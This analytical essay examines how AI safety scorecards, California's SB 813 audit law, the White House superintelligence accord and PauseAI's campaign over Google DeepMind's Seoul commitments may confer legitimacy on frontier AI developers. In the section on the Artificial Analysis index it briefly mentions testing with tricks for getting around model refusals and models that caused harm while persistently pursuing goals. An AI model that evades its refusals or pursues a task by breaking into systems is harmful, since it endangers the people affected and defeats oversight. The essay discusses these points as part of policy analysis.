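Most people who hear about the July 2026 AI Safety Index will hear about it from a reporter, so its effect on a company's reputation depends on what reporters put first. Of nine headlines about the Index, seven led with the industry's failure and two with the winner. Axios and public radio's *Here & Now* led with the weakening of safety pledges, while eWeek led with the fact that no company scored above a C+. In the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun, 민's *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (2026) reported that AI companies were absorbed in development while safety slipped back. The Agence France-Presse (AFP) story ran under headlines about failure at NDTV, Digital Journal and the Brazilian newspaper Estado de Minas (*Indústria global de IA não atende padrões de segurança, alerta relatório*, 2026).

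The other two headlines qualified the praise. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East followed "Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index" with "But No AI Firm Earns Above a C+", and Krishan put "safest" in quotation marks.

The opening lines were more favorable to Anthropic. Axios, eWeek and 민 opened with the failure, but AFP, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East and Krishan opened with Anthropic's first place. The MIT Sloan magazine's first sentence shares so many words with AFP's that it looks like a rewrite, but it ends with the source of the data where AFP went on to mention the industry's failure. If it is a rewrite, that edit turned a mixed verdict into praise, leaving only the headline and subheading to correct it. 민 wrote that even Anthropic, with the highest score, managed only a C+, which is harder to trim in this way.

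Reporters also treated changes in rank as news. Axios and AFP both reported that Meta had climbed from sixth place to fourth. Meta's score rose from 1.10 to 1.32, but it would have come fourth even with its old score, because xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai, which had been ahead of it, fell to 0.65 and 0.88. AFP's story, as published by NDTV, also swapped two of the Future of Life Institute's rankings, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth.

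Reporters can use a ranking to shame low scorers as well as to praise the leader. When the previous edition came out in December 2025, Kulp's headline in Fortune listed Meta, DeepSeek and xAI as earning "some of the worst grades possible" and did not mention Anthropic.

### First place as an accusation

First place can also hurt the company that holds it, as Krishan's article shows. He opened with Anthropic, the "safest AI company in the world", facing questions about whether its technology had helped target a girls' school in Iran, in a strike that killed around 120 girls. The Washington Post first reported the possible link. According to Krishan, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he didn't know how the military had used the system. Amodei also said that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human still made the final decision.

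The ranking turned what would have been Krishan's story about a military contractor into a harsher one about a contradiction. He then argued that if the top-ranked company is in this position, the others must be worse. That doesn't follow, because an overall grade across six domains does not measure military conduct separately, and the reviewers had singled out Anthropic for its military conduct. In February, Anthropic had also refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract.

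Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the Index, gave Krishan a more careful criticism. She said Anthropic had defined its safeguards by type of use rather than by outcome, so a fatal mistake by the model might not break any of the company's rules. Her comment concerns a detail of Anthropic's policy and is unlikely to be read as an endorsement.

### What graded companies do with a grade

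Mistral, which came last with a failing grade, rejected the test. It told AFP that the framework did not suit its approach to developing models. It used its response to Axios to make a case for its products, saying that business customers decide how to adapt its downloadable models and can build in the controls they need. It added that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is also a risk.

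Openness explains only part of the ranking. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release models that anyone can download, and both scored higher than xAI, whose leading models are closed. The five companies that answered the institute's survey hold the first five places, and the four that did not hold the last four. Answering counts toward the grade and gives reviewers more evidence, so not answering probably lowers a company's score. Companies that neglect safety may also be less inclined to answer. Either way, the four apparently did not think a better grade was worth the effort of answering.

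Testing the fear that first place brings a company customers, staff or political standing requires different evidence, such as advertisements, investor papers, job postings or testimony in which a company cites its rank. Axios, AFP, Krishan and eWeek report no such use. That is only weak evidence that companies don't use their ranks this way, because the first three published within two days of the Index, too soon to report what companies later did with their grades.

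Safety results may not yet be much of a selling point. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, found that almost all leading developers publish their models' results on tests of capability, such as programming, but few publish results on tests of responsible behavior. A company that expected safety scores to win customers would have good reason to publish them too. However, these are tests of models, not grades for companies, and a company may be quicker to quote praise from outsiders than to publish its own results.

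### A transparency score that rose and fell

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led comparison of how much companies disclose, rose 21 points between 2023 and 2024, but by 2025 it was only 3 points above its 2023 level. Companies disclose least about training data, computing power and what happens once people use the models.

Stanford HAI's chapter highlights summarized the latest change as "AI companies grew less transparent this year". But Wan and colleagues noted that new indicators and newly added companies caused part of the fall. Such changes can lower the average score even if no company becomes more secretive. Scoring the same companies on the same indicators in both years would show how much their conduct changed. The same comparison should be made for 2023 and 2024 before crediting that rise to competition for good scores.

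The drop matters more to the legitimacy dispute than its cause does. If scores can fall 18 points in one edition, a company that builds its reputation on one is taking a risk. Graders can withdraw credit by asking harder questions, which caused part of this drop.

This index is also a poor example of endorsement, because companies earn points for disclosure regardless of what they disclose. A company could earn full marks by accurately describing a reckless project. An abolitionist might even welcome that, since opponents of a project need to know about it. But readers who take "transparent" to mean "trustworthy" will still see a high score as more of an endorsement than it is.

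### Scores for people who are going to buy

eWeek, writing for people who buy software for companies, warned them not to treat the AI Safety Index as a product guide. The grades are "not certifications" of how a model performs, and the article calls the C+ ceiling a governance gap, "not a simple ranking of safe and unsafe vendors". It advises buyers to ask for current test results, incident procedures and an explanation of any important change to a company's safety commitments. That last request could put some commercial pressure behind a broken promise to pause. But eWeek's advice is about choosing a supplier with care, and a buyer who follows it will usually still buy from one of them.

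On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a newer index for such buyers. It scores how well a model refuses harmful requests while answering harmless ones. In *Toward a safer future* (2026), Artificial Analysis presents the index as a way for buyers and other users to find a model that suits their purposes. The index combines four public tests with a new one that uses common tricks for getting around refusals. Such tricks are worth testing because, in the results that Stanford HAI reviewed from another benchmark, AILuminate, several leading models rated "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when testers tried to break its defenses.

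Artificial Analysis takes a weighted mean of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. It includes the second rate because otherwise "a model that refused everything would receive the highest score". For example, if refusals counted for two thirds of a simple weighted average, a model that refused everything would get 67%, while one that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would get 90%.

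That is sensible for someone choosing a product, because a model that answers nothing is useless. But it also builds an answer to the abolitionists' question into the scoring. They think the safest course is not to build or release the next model, and that restraint receives no score.

Industry partners helped decide which harms the index should cover first. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and Artificial Analysis says its industry partners identified these as the most concerning. It launched the index together with a list of risks for businesses, which it developed with Nvidia and Microsoft and with support from 24 other organizations, including the security company CrowdStrike and the model developer AI21. Several partners sell AI models or tools for securing them, though they did not necessarily influence any model's score.

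The list covers cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. It does not include loss of control over very capable systems, though harmful use of software tools is planned for later. Artificial Analysis introduces the index with recent incidents in which models caused harm while persistently pursuing their goals, but a test of refusals would miss most such behavior. A model can refuse every request for a weapon and still break into a computer while carrying out a harmless task. The company calls the index a first step and plans to widen it. Until then, a reader who sees only the words "Safety Index" could assume that a high score covers far more risks than the index tests.

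Mistral's complaint would also apply here. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own services, but runs downloadable models without separate safety filters, because a determined wrongdoer could run them that way too. A business that added its own filters would be using a safer product than the one that was scored.

### When a verdict becomes a permission

A good grade from a nonprofit or a trade publication gives a company no legal rights. An assessment amounts to permission when the law lets a company do something, or avoid a legal burden, because of the result. California considered a rule that would let companies avoid a legal burden in this way.

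CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces the changes to Senate Bill 813, a California proposal for independent checks on AI. In an early version, the state's Attorney General would have designated private organizations to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, and the plaintiff would have had to overcome that presumption to win. The certifier could have withdrawn its certificate from a model that no longer met its requirements. Certification would have given developers partial protection from liability, and abolitionists could have cited that protection as an example of the law legitimizing frontier development.

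Legislators later dropped the shield from the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyzes a June 2026 version that would have required the most qualified auditors to be able to verify that a system's level of risk was "appropriate", given its purpose, its likely misuse and the severity of possible harm. That is closer to an absolute standard than most scorecards come, although its strictness depends on who decides what is appropriate. AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it, so the associations evidently did not see audits as an easy way to win approval.

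Governor Gavin Newsom signed a weaker bill on 9 September. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), instructs a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The requirement to verify that the risk is appropriate is gone. On permission and protection, the law provides that:

- no company needs an audit in order to develop, deploy or operate AI in California;
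- the law does not amount to a state endorsement of any AI system, and the agency must post a similar notice beside its criteria for auditors;
- failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself make a company liable;
- in a lawsuit over harm, "the fact that an audit has been performed" under such a standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

The last provision is the only one that benefits companies, and it oddly makes the fact of an audit relevant rather than the result. A company could try to use an audit as evidence of care even if the auditor found serious faults, though the person suing it would presumably point to those faults. In Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, lawyers concede that the meaning is unclear but think courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. They tell developers that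 an audit may give them some protection, and advise investors to ask questions if a company has no audit record.

This is the most direct evidence so far that outside assessment can bring a company an advantage. The lawyers advise developers to make a deliberate, documented decision about whether to have an audit, but they don't recommend having one. They gave this advice before California had designated any auditors under the law. GovBuddy's text allows an auditor to charge the company it examines, but the fee must be at market rates and can't depend on the result. The law attaches the advantage to audits and provides no benefit for a grade from the Future of Life Institute or SaferAI.

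The notice about endorsement suggests that legislators foresaw the misunderstanding abolitionists worry about, but it may not be enough to prevent it. CBS News reported the signing under the headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, although the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the arrangement a "voluntary flexible framework". A reader of that headline could reasonably conclude that any AI product on sale in California has passed an audit.

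A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, anyone selling such audits in California must register with the state, and every audit report must describe the audit's limitations. Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered recommendations, due by 16 November, on placing auditors inside frontier companies and on a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models. Abolitionists have more reason to care about the switch than about the audits, because an auditor's findings can't stop development unless someone has the power to act on them.

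In a June 2026 essay quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Amodei says frontier models should undergo testing and auditing as airplanes do. If a model failed to meet high standards, its release "should be blocked or reversed". A model that passed would have government approval, which would count for far more than a C+ from a nonprofit. Reformists can defend that outcome because officials could also refuse approval. For abolitionists, it depends on how high the standard is, and Amodei's company has an obvious interest in where it is set because its own models would have to pass.

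### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company promised four layers of control: measures to monitor its models, an internal team that checks those measures, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

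None of the four layers gives a company legal protection or official approval to proceed, and the accord does not restrict a company that fails. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to write standards and best practices themselves.

The auditor's task is also narrow. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", in the wording quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A company with weak controls could pass if they worked as it intended. SaferAI asks how much risk a company is willing to accept, and the Future of Life Institute asks whether it has a credible plan for controlling superhuman systems. The accord's auditor is not instructed to ask either question,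 or whether the company should be building such systems.

Yet the accord does more for the companies' public standing than any scorecard has visibly done. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the measures are meant to give customers and the public greater confidence. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, posted that the commitments "should give people more confidence" that each company's technology will work as intended, according to The Western Journal. He wrote this the day after the signing, before any of the promised audits could have produced a report. The Western Journal article also quotes a White House statement celebrating the country for "once again pushing the technological frontier forward".

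This is a much clearer case of legitimation than the AI Safety Index, and it required no ranking. Anthropic, graded C+, and xAI, graded F, signed the same text, and Zuckerberg's reassurance applied to both companies.

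## PauseAI holds Google DeepMind to a safety promise, 2025

Most of the companies that signed the White House accord had already made voluntary safety promises at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. A year later PauseAI accused Google DeepMind of breaking two of those promises. PauseAI is an international group that wants a pause in frontier development, but in this campaign it asked only for prompt and complete reports on safety tests.

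### What Google promised and what it published

Sixteen companies, including Google, signed the promises at first. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered paragraphs, of which four bear on the dispute:

- Paragraph I: companies will assess a model's risks before deploying it and should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate".
- Paragraph IV: they will not develop or deploy a model at all if they can't keep its risks below thresholds set in advance.
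- Paragraph VII: they will tell the public how they carry out paragraphs I to VI, unless this would increase risk or give away too many commercial secrets.
- Paragraph VIII: they will explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders help to assess the risks.

The text sets no deadline for reporting on a new model. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a background paper for the campaign, and TIME give this sequence for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's most advanced model at the time:

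| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Released the model as "experimental", without a safety report |
| 3 April | Explained to TechCrunch that experimental releases don't get a model card, the document in which it reports safety tests |
| 9 April | Told Fortune that it had tested the model before release, but not whether the UK AI Security Institute had |
| 16 April | Published a short model card that did not mention outside testers |
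| 28 April | Added 17 pages of test results and a mention of "third-party external testers", without names |
| August | Named three testers to TIME and said the UK institute got the model only after its release |

Google had meanwhile offered the "experimental" model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

PauseAI claimed that Google had violated paragraph I in spirit and paragraph VIII explicitly, by not saying whether governments took part even when reporters asked. The second charge is stronger. Google could cite the words "as appropriate" in its defense on paragraph I, but the exception for commercial secrets is in paragraph VII and does not extend to VIII. Its best defense on VIII is that the paragraph sets no deadline and that Google did answer, five months after the release.

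A spokesperson told TIME that Google was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that the UK institute and others had checked Gemini 2.5. The institute could have checked the model despite getting access late, but tests that begin after a model's release can't inform the decision to release it.

Other outsiders may have started earlier. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that unnamed evaluators had access to the model, with its safety filters off, for more than three weeks before deployment. However, it lists the version as "Preview 05-06", apparently named for 6 May, six weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro was first released to the public. Whether the testing happened before deployment therefore depends on what Google counts as deployment.

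### The protest and the letter

On 30 June PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office with the message "Stick to your commitments". In *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), PauseAI demanded that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for safety reports on all future models, and state which agencies and outside groups tested each model and when.

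*DeepMind Protest*, an apparently earlier invitation, called on the company to commit to letting outsiders attack its models before release. By the time of the protest, PauseAI was instead asking Google to keep a promise it had already made, which is harder for a company to refuse in public.

The event page for PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* lists 129 attendees, while Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* puts the crowd at "just a few dozen".

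PauseAI's volunteers then emailed their members of Parliament. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to DeepMind's chief executive and published on 29 August, repeats the three demands. Its page lists 63 signatories from more than ten parties in the UK Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Press reports gave 60.

### Why PauseAI chose a broken promise

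PauseAI conceded on its protest page that today's models "aren't dangerous enough to cause mass destruction". But it worried that if companies could ignore their promises while the risks were fairly low, nobody could expect to hold them to account when the systems might threaten human survival. In the background paper, it said it also aimed to maintain the legitimacy of the international AI safety summits and help future regulation pass.

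The group also hoped to gain standing. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a 2026 review by the British chapter's lead organizer, says PauseAI may push for lesser measures both to make AI safer and to gain "influence or credibility". The review cites the letter as an example and says it helped establish the group's voice in British AI policy.

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group chose Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Other companies had similar records. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first model card. xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025).

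PauseAI judged Google against the company's own promise, without using a ranking or a standard of acceptable risk. It therefore did not have to argue about what a good safety report should contain. The weakness of this approach is that a company can lower the standard by promising less, as Anthropic did when it gave up its pause commitment in 2026.

### Would compliance have been enough?

PauseAI's protest page implies that the group would still want Google to pause even if the company kept its promises on time. It calls "a moratorium on frontier AI development" the group's ultimate goal, to last until advanced systems can be made safe, and then says "we need one thing right now: basic accountability". But the page also says "Our ask is simple", and it never says outright that a company that keeps all its promises should still stop development.

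The letter does not mention the moratorium. Its signatories warn that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but they complain that Google's conduct "undermines global efforts to develop AI safely" and call artificial general intelligence perhaps "humanity's most consequential undertaking", one that demands the highest standards. A reader could easily conclude that they want Google to build it carefully. One signatory, the Bishop of Oxford, wrote of "the trust necessary for responsible innovation".

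The letter did not say that PauseAI wants frontier development paused, and neither did the press coverage. TIME and Nolan both called PauseAI an activist group without explaining this goal, so their readers could infer it only from the group's name.

This gives abolitionists a good reason to object. Google could satisfy all three demands and keep building, delayed only by the time it takes to finish a report. It could also answer the letter by saying that it was keeping its commitments, without defending frontier development. If the public accepts that answer, the campaign will have helped Google by making compliance the test of acceptable conduct.

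PauseAI's wish to protect the legitimacy of the summits may also help legitimize frontier development, since the companies promised at Seoul to develop frontier AI "responsibly", not to ask whether they should develop it. But an abolitionist can want the summits to have authority without extending it to the companies, because governments would need somewhere to negotiate the global pause that PauseAI wants.

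PauseAI could have based the campaign on paragraph IV, a pause commitment much closer to its own goal, and asked Google to show where its thresholds were and what it would do on reaching them. But a breach of that paragraph would have been far harder to prove than a late report, which outsiders could establish from dates alone. They would have had to show that the model's risks exceeded limits that Google helped to set, largely from Google's own tests.

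### What a proven breach can do

A breach with a known date is better evidence than a prediction that companies will break their word. Miller concluded in TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for "real regulation". Similar lapses at other companies support him, since they make it less likely that Google was just careless once. But a broken promise, like a failing grade, supports regulation more directly than it supports a pause.

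The letter also won support that a call for a pause probably would not have. The six signatories quoted on its page all want Google to be more open or to take safety more seriously, but none asks for a pause, which is PauseAI's goal, or even for a new law. Baroness Kidron wrote that voluntary promises "only work if they're transparent", which leaves open whether transparent ones would be enough.

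PauseAI UK kept in touch with the MPs who signed the letter. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group proposed and helped organize a December 2025 parliamentary debate on AI safety, in which several of those MPs spoke, and drafted some of the speeches. The review was partly an appeal for funds, and a commenter asked how many MPs had used the group's notes. The review acknowledges "large short-term incentives to water down our demands" and describes the name PauseAI as a safeguard against doing so. Press coverage of the letter suggests that the name is better at reminding the group of its goal than at telling others what that goal is.

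### Google's next flagship model

Google reported more promptly on Gemini 3 Pro, which it released on 18 November 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz noted on his blog, thezvi, that the safety results came with the release this time, not a month later. He was disappointed by how little Google disclosed about outside testing and asked why it did not name the testers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google did name Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode in its launch publicity, the same three it had named to TIME in August.

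PauseAI UK's review says that Google also gave the UK institute access to Gemini 3 Pro before release. In January 2026 a parliamentarian assumed this was true and asked whether four other companies had done the same, in a question reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on which models it can test, citing commercial and security sensitivities. The public therefore still depends on the companies for much of the information PauseAI wanted disclosed.

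Google DeepMind disclosed in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that the model had solved 11 of 12 hard problems in one set of hacking tests and had crossed a warning threshold for cyberattacks. Outsiders had tested a similar earlier version, not the final one. Google concluded that the model had reached none of the company's critical capability levels and was "acceptable for deployment". Because Google complied better this time, abolitionists could cite these results on the day of the release, but Google still chose the thresholds and decided whether to proceed.

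It is hard to say how much of this PauseAI achieved. Its influence is clearest in Google's disclosure to TIME, because the company had not answered the same question in April but did when a reporter asked about the letter. The better timing could have other causes. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) had publicized the problem almost three months before the protest, and Google published a model card for another model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, on 1 August, before the letter appeared.

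Google may have been returning to its usual practice when it gave the UK institute early access. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had given the institute earlier Gemini models to evaluate. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, date the testing partnership to November 2023 and do not mention PauseAI's campaign.

Less has happened on binding rules. Before the 2024 election, Peter Kyle, who later became the UK's technology secretary, said he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. But by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI. Since the letter, PauseAI UK has proposed amendments to a cybersecurity bill and started campaigning for a law on developers' liability. These were still proposals when PauseAI UK wrote its review.

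Campaigning over a specific safety promise did not stop PauseAI from asking for a pause. In February 2026 it helped organize a London march that drew about 300 people, though a commenter on the review estimated that only half had come with PauseAI and the rest with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms.

### The hunger strikes

Three days after the letter, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. He called on the company's management, directors and employees to "immediately stop their reckless actions", as The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported. Anthropic had come first in the AI Safety Index that July, but he did not exempt it on that account, and it could not have met his demand by publishing a better report.

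Reichstadter's demand for a halt avoids the objection to PauseAI's campaign, because nobody could mistake a promptly published model card for a halt. But he had no broken promise to prove, and politicians who worried about AI but opposed a halt could not support his demand.

Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a similar strike outside Google DeepMind on 5 September, with a placard that read "Google stop the AI race", according to Dazed. His specific request was more modest, a public statement from Hassabis that DeepMind would halt frontier development if all the other major companies agreed to do the same. That would have been another voluntary promise, and someone would have had to check whether DeepMind kept it.

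Trazzi and PauseAI also worked together. In October, PauseAI UK held a screening in the UK Parliament of his documentary about SB 1047, a proposed California AI safety law. The same commenter recalled hearing that only one or two MPs came.

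## Calling Anthropic the least bad lab

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was due to start work at Anthropic two and a half months after Guido Reichstadter began his hunger strike outside its office, shared some of Reichstadter's fears. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic*, wrote that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk". But he felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors, because he thought better of its attitude to safety.

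Calling Anthropic the least bad lab also ranks AI companies, though without criteria or scores. People who hold this view may choose on that basis to work for Anthropic, use its chatbot or trust what it says about AI risk, and those choices bring the company staff, money and influence.

### The case for a careful company

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the danger from AI depends heavily on how people build it. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that because several organizations can build powerful systems, a careful one can reduce the risk from all of them. It can publish safety techniques for others to adopt, show by example that responsible practices are possible, and share risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it can make the total risk lower than if Anthropic did not exist.

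Amodei describes how the race works in recruitment. He says many of the people Anthropic hired came because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures and names no practice. Still, the head of a graded company is confirming part of the objection to grading, that a reputation for safety attracts staff. Amodei sees this as a benefit because it leads rivals to adopt more responsible practices. An abolitionist can believe all of this and still object that the new staff help build frontier systems.

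He also admits "a real tension" in the strategy. Anthropic can do more to raise other labs' standards if it leads the field, but "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Carlsmith made a similar case with more doubts. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do several things that AI companies are unusually well placed to do: study frontier models and share the results, demonstrate alarming behavior, set good norms, and advocate the right regulations and pauses. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. But he noted that this comparison also has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and he was wary of any argument that relied on the company doing these things at crippling commercial cost.

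He did not think his decision depended on whether Anthropic does more good than harm, because one person's work can be good inside a harmful institution. He would help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He acknowledged a serious objection to this work, that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey such documents.

Carlsmith thought that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to develop superintelligence with present knowledge. He thought the only viable justification for trying was that someone else might do it anyway. He came close to an abolitionist's view of what the world should do, but made a reformist's career choice. A reader asked why he had not signed the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, as several employees of AI companies had. He replied that he supported the right kind of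 global prohibition but had not worked out what he thought of the statement's demand for public support.

He also considered whether his joining would make people trust Anthropic too much. He conceded that "there is in fact some signal here" and said he was publishing his reasons partly so that readers could see how far his endorsement went. His post makes this clear to anyone who reads it, but people who hear only that a well-known writer on AI risk chose Anthropic get the ranking without the warning, as would people who saw Soares's list without its footnote.

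### Is it wrong to join?

Most of the critics below accept, or at least do not dispute, that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, but they deny that this is a good enough reason to join, fund or trust the company. Remmelt Ellen is the main exception, because he thinks Anthropic's founders made the race worse.

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, objects on moral grounds to joining any AI lab. That objection does not depend on Anthropic's rank, because if it is wrong to help build something that may kill everyone, it is still wrong at the company that does it most carefully.

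The blogger Scott Alexander named a broader version of this view SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* quotes Alexander's definition, under which employees worried about AI should quit "regardless of whether they think their company is morally better than its competitors". Under the same definition, companies and countries should also stop, even if they expect others to keep racing.

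Alexander supports a global pause but opposes SURA. In Mowshowitz's summary of the argument, a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival comes from scenarios where companies keep building. In those scenarios, it matters whether the companies employ people who take the danger seriously, and SURA would have those people leave.

Mowshowitz agrees that people should not stake everything on a pause, and that it would do harm if every such employee left. But he thinks one more resignation could help or hurt, and that people who quit while raising the alarm clearly help the campaign for a pause. He calls racing to superintelligence "rather deontologically evil", meaning wrong regardless of the results. He grants that someone might decide to do it anyway after weighing the harms and benefits, but rejects the excuse that others would do it if they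 didn't.

This dispute depends largely on how likely a careful company is to succeed. Alexander puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25%, but gives the plan without a global pause at least a 90% chance of working if it is executed very well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect a company with a lead of 6 to 12 months to solve the problem of making superintelligence safe. If Habryka is right, Anthropic's greater care changes the outcome very little, so it offers little to weigh against the moral objection.

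Carlsmith had anticipated the moral objection. His intuition was that people he knew doing safety work at Anthropic were acting rightly, and he took this as evidence that an institution's harmfulness does not settle whether working there is wrong. He also considered the argument that Anthropic should act as it would want every company to act, and therefore stop. He answered that some competitors intend to keep going whatever Anthropic does. This suggests that stopping alone would not end the race, but it does not show that Anthropic is justified in taking part.

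### Did a careful competitor speed up the race?

In 2023, Ellen argued that responsible scaling policies wrongly assume companies can manage the risks. He also challenges the ranking itself by examining how Anthropic's founders affected the pace of AI, beginning with their years at OpenAI.

Amodei helped lead the teams that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. Ellen says, based on the journalist Karen Hao's reporting, that Amodei pushed to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer, although colleagues suggested growing more gradually. Amodei and several later co-founders also published research on how models improve with more data, computing power and size, which showed competitors where to invest. They reasoned that somebody would soon scale up language models anyway, and that getting ahead would give careful people time to make the models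 safe.

Ellen doubts that anyone else would have built a product like ChatGPT soon. Google had invented the underlying technique but did not invest heavily in it until ChatGPT appeared, and no team in China could have raised the money without proof that the product would sell. He guesses that OpenAI brought such a product forward by at least a few years, and he thinks no later safety work can make up for that. He also thinks that founding a second company to compete with OpenAI added to the damage.

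Ellen's evidence is better on the founders than on the company, because GPT-3 came out in 2020 and Anthropic did not exist until 2021. If Google's leaders moved only after ChatGPT, the decisive push came from a product that OpenAI released after Amodei's group had left. Ellen also says that he is making one side's case. Still, he identifies a gap in Carlsmith's comparison. Comparing today's industry with and without Anthropic takes the race as given, and so leaves out the part Anthropic's founders played in starting it.

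Jacob Coxon, who trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning from Anthropic in September 2026, described how belief in a careful company can feed the race. According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them well but believed that nobody else would behave responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first.

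Coxon ranked Anthropic higher for understanding but gave both companies the same failing grade for conduct. His account also shows why it is dangerous for a company to judge itself the least bad. A company that believes this has a reason to hurry, and when it does, it confirms the other companies' fears.

### Does the record support the trust?

Mikhail Samin, who campaigns on AI risk, accepts that the other frontier companies are worse than Anthropic. He objects that Anthropic's staff and supporters trust it as if it were a different kind of organization, when it has behaved like an ordinary company trying to win. He bases this mainly on the changes to its responsible scaling policy and on three episodes.

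- **The frontier.** The early investor Dustin Moskovitz came away from talks with Amodei believing that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as better than its peers on most common tests. Some employees replied that holding back had been a strategy for a time, never an explicit commitment.
- **Secret agreements.** Some departing employees signed contracts that forbade them to criticize Anthropic or to reveal that they had promised not to. The company dropped the practice in July 2024, after Habryka exposed it. A co-founder said that the agreements conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.
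- **California's SB 1047.** Anthropic opposed letting the state penalize a company for careless safety practices before any catastrophe had happened, on the grounds that nobody yet knew the best practices. By Samin's count it got most of the amendments it asked for, but it never formally supported the bill. He grants that its mildly favorable final letter did more good than silence.

Some of Samin's other claims rest on sources he does not name, so outsiders cannot check them. These three episodes are better documented, and the replies mostly dispute what Anthropic meant, not what it did. The episodes show that people who relied on Anthropic's reputation, including an investor who had spoken to Amodei directly, sometimes expected more than they got, though this doesn't mean its safety work is worthless.

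Samin attributes Anthropic's better conduct on SB 1047 to pressure from its own employees. If he is right, safety-minded employees can improve the company's conduct, which is an argument for the race to the top and against a general walkout. He still asks employees who advance the company's general AI capabilities to consider stopping, or else to press for stronger governance.

According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin asked what Anthropic really is, citing its computing deals worth $500 billion, its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and its remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with decisions that had lost the company money or goodwill, including delaying its Mythos model, strictly filtering biological information, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and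 giving 5% of its stock to a fund for public benefit.

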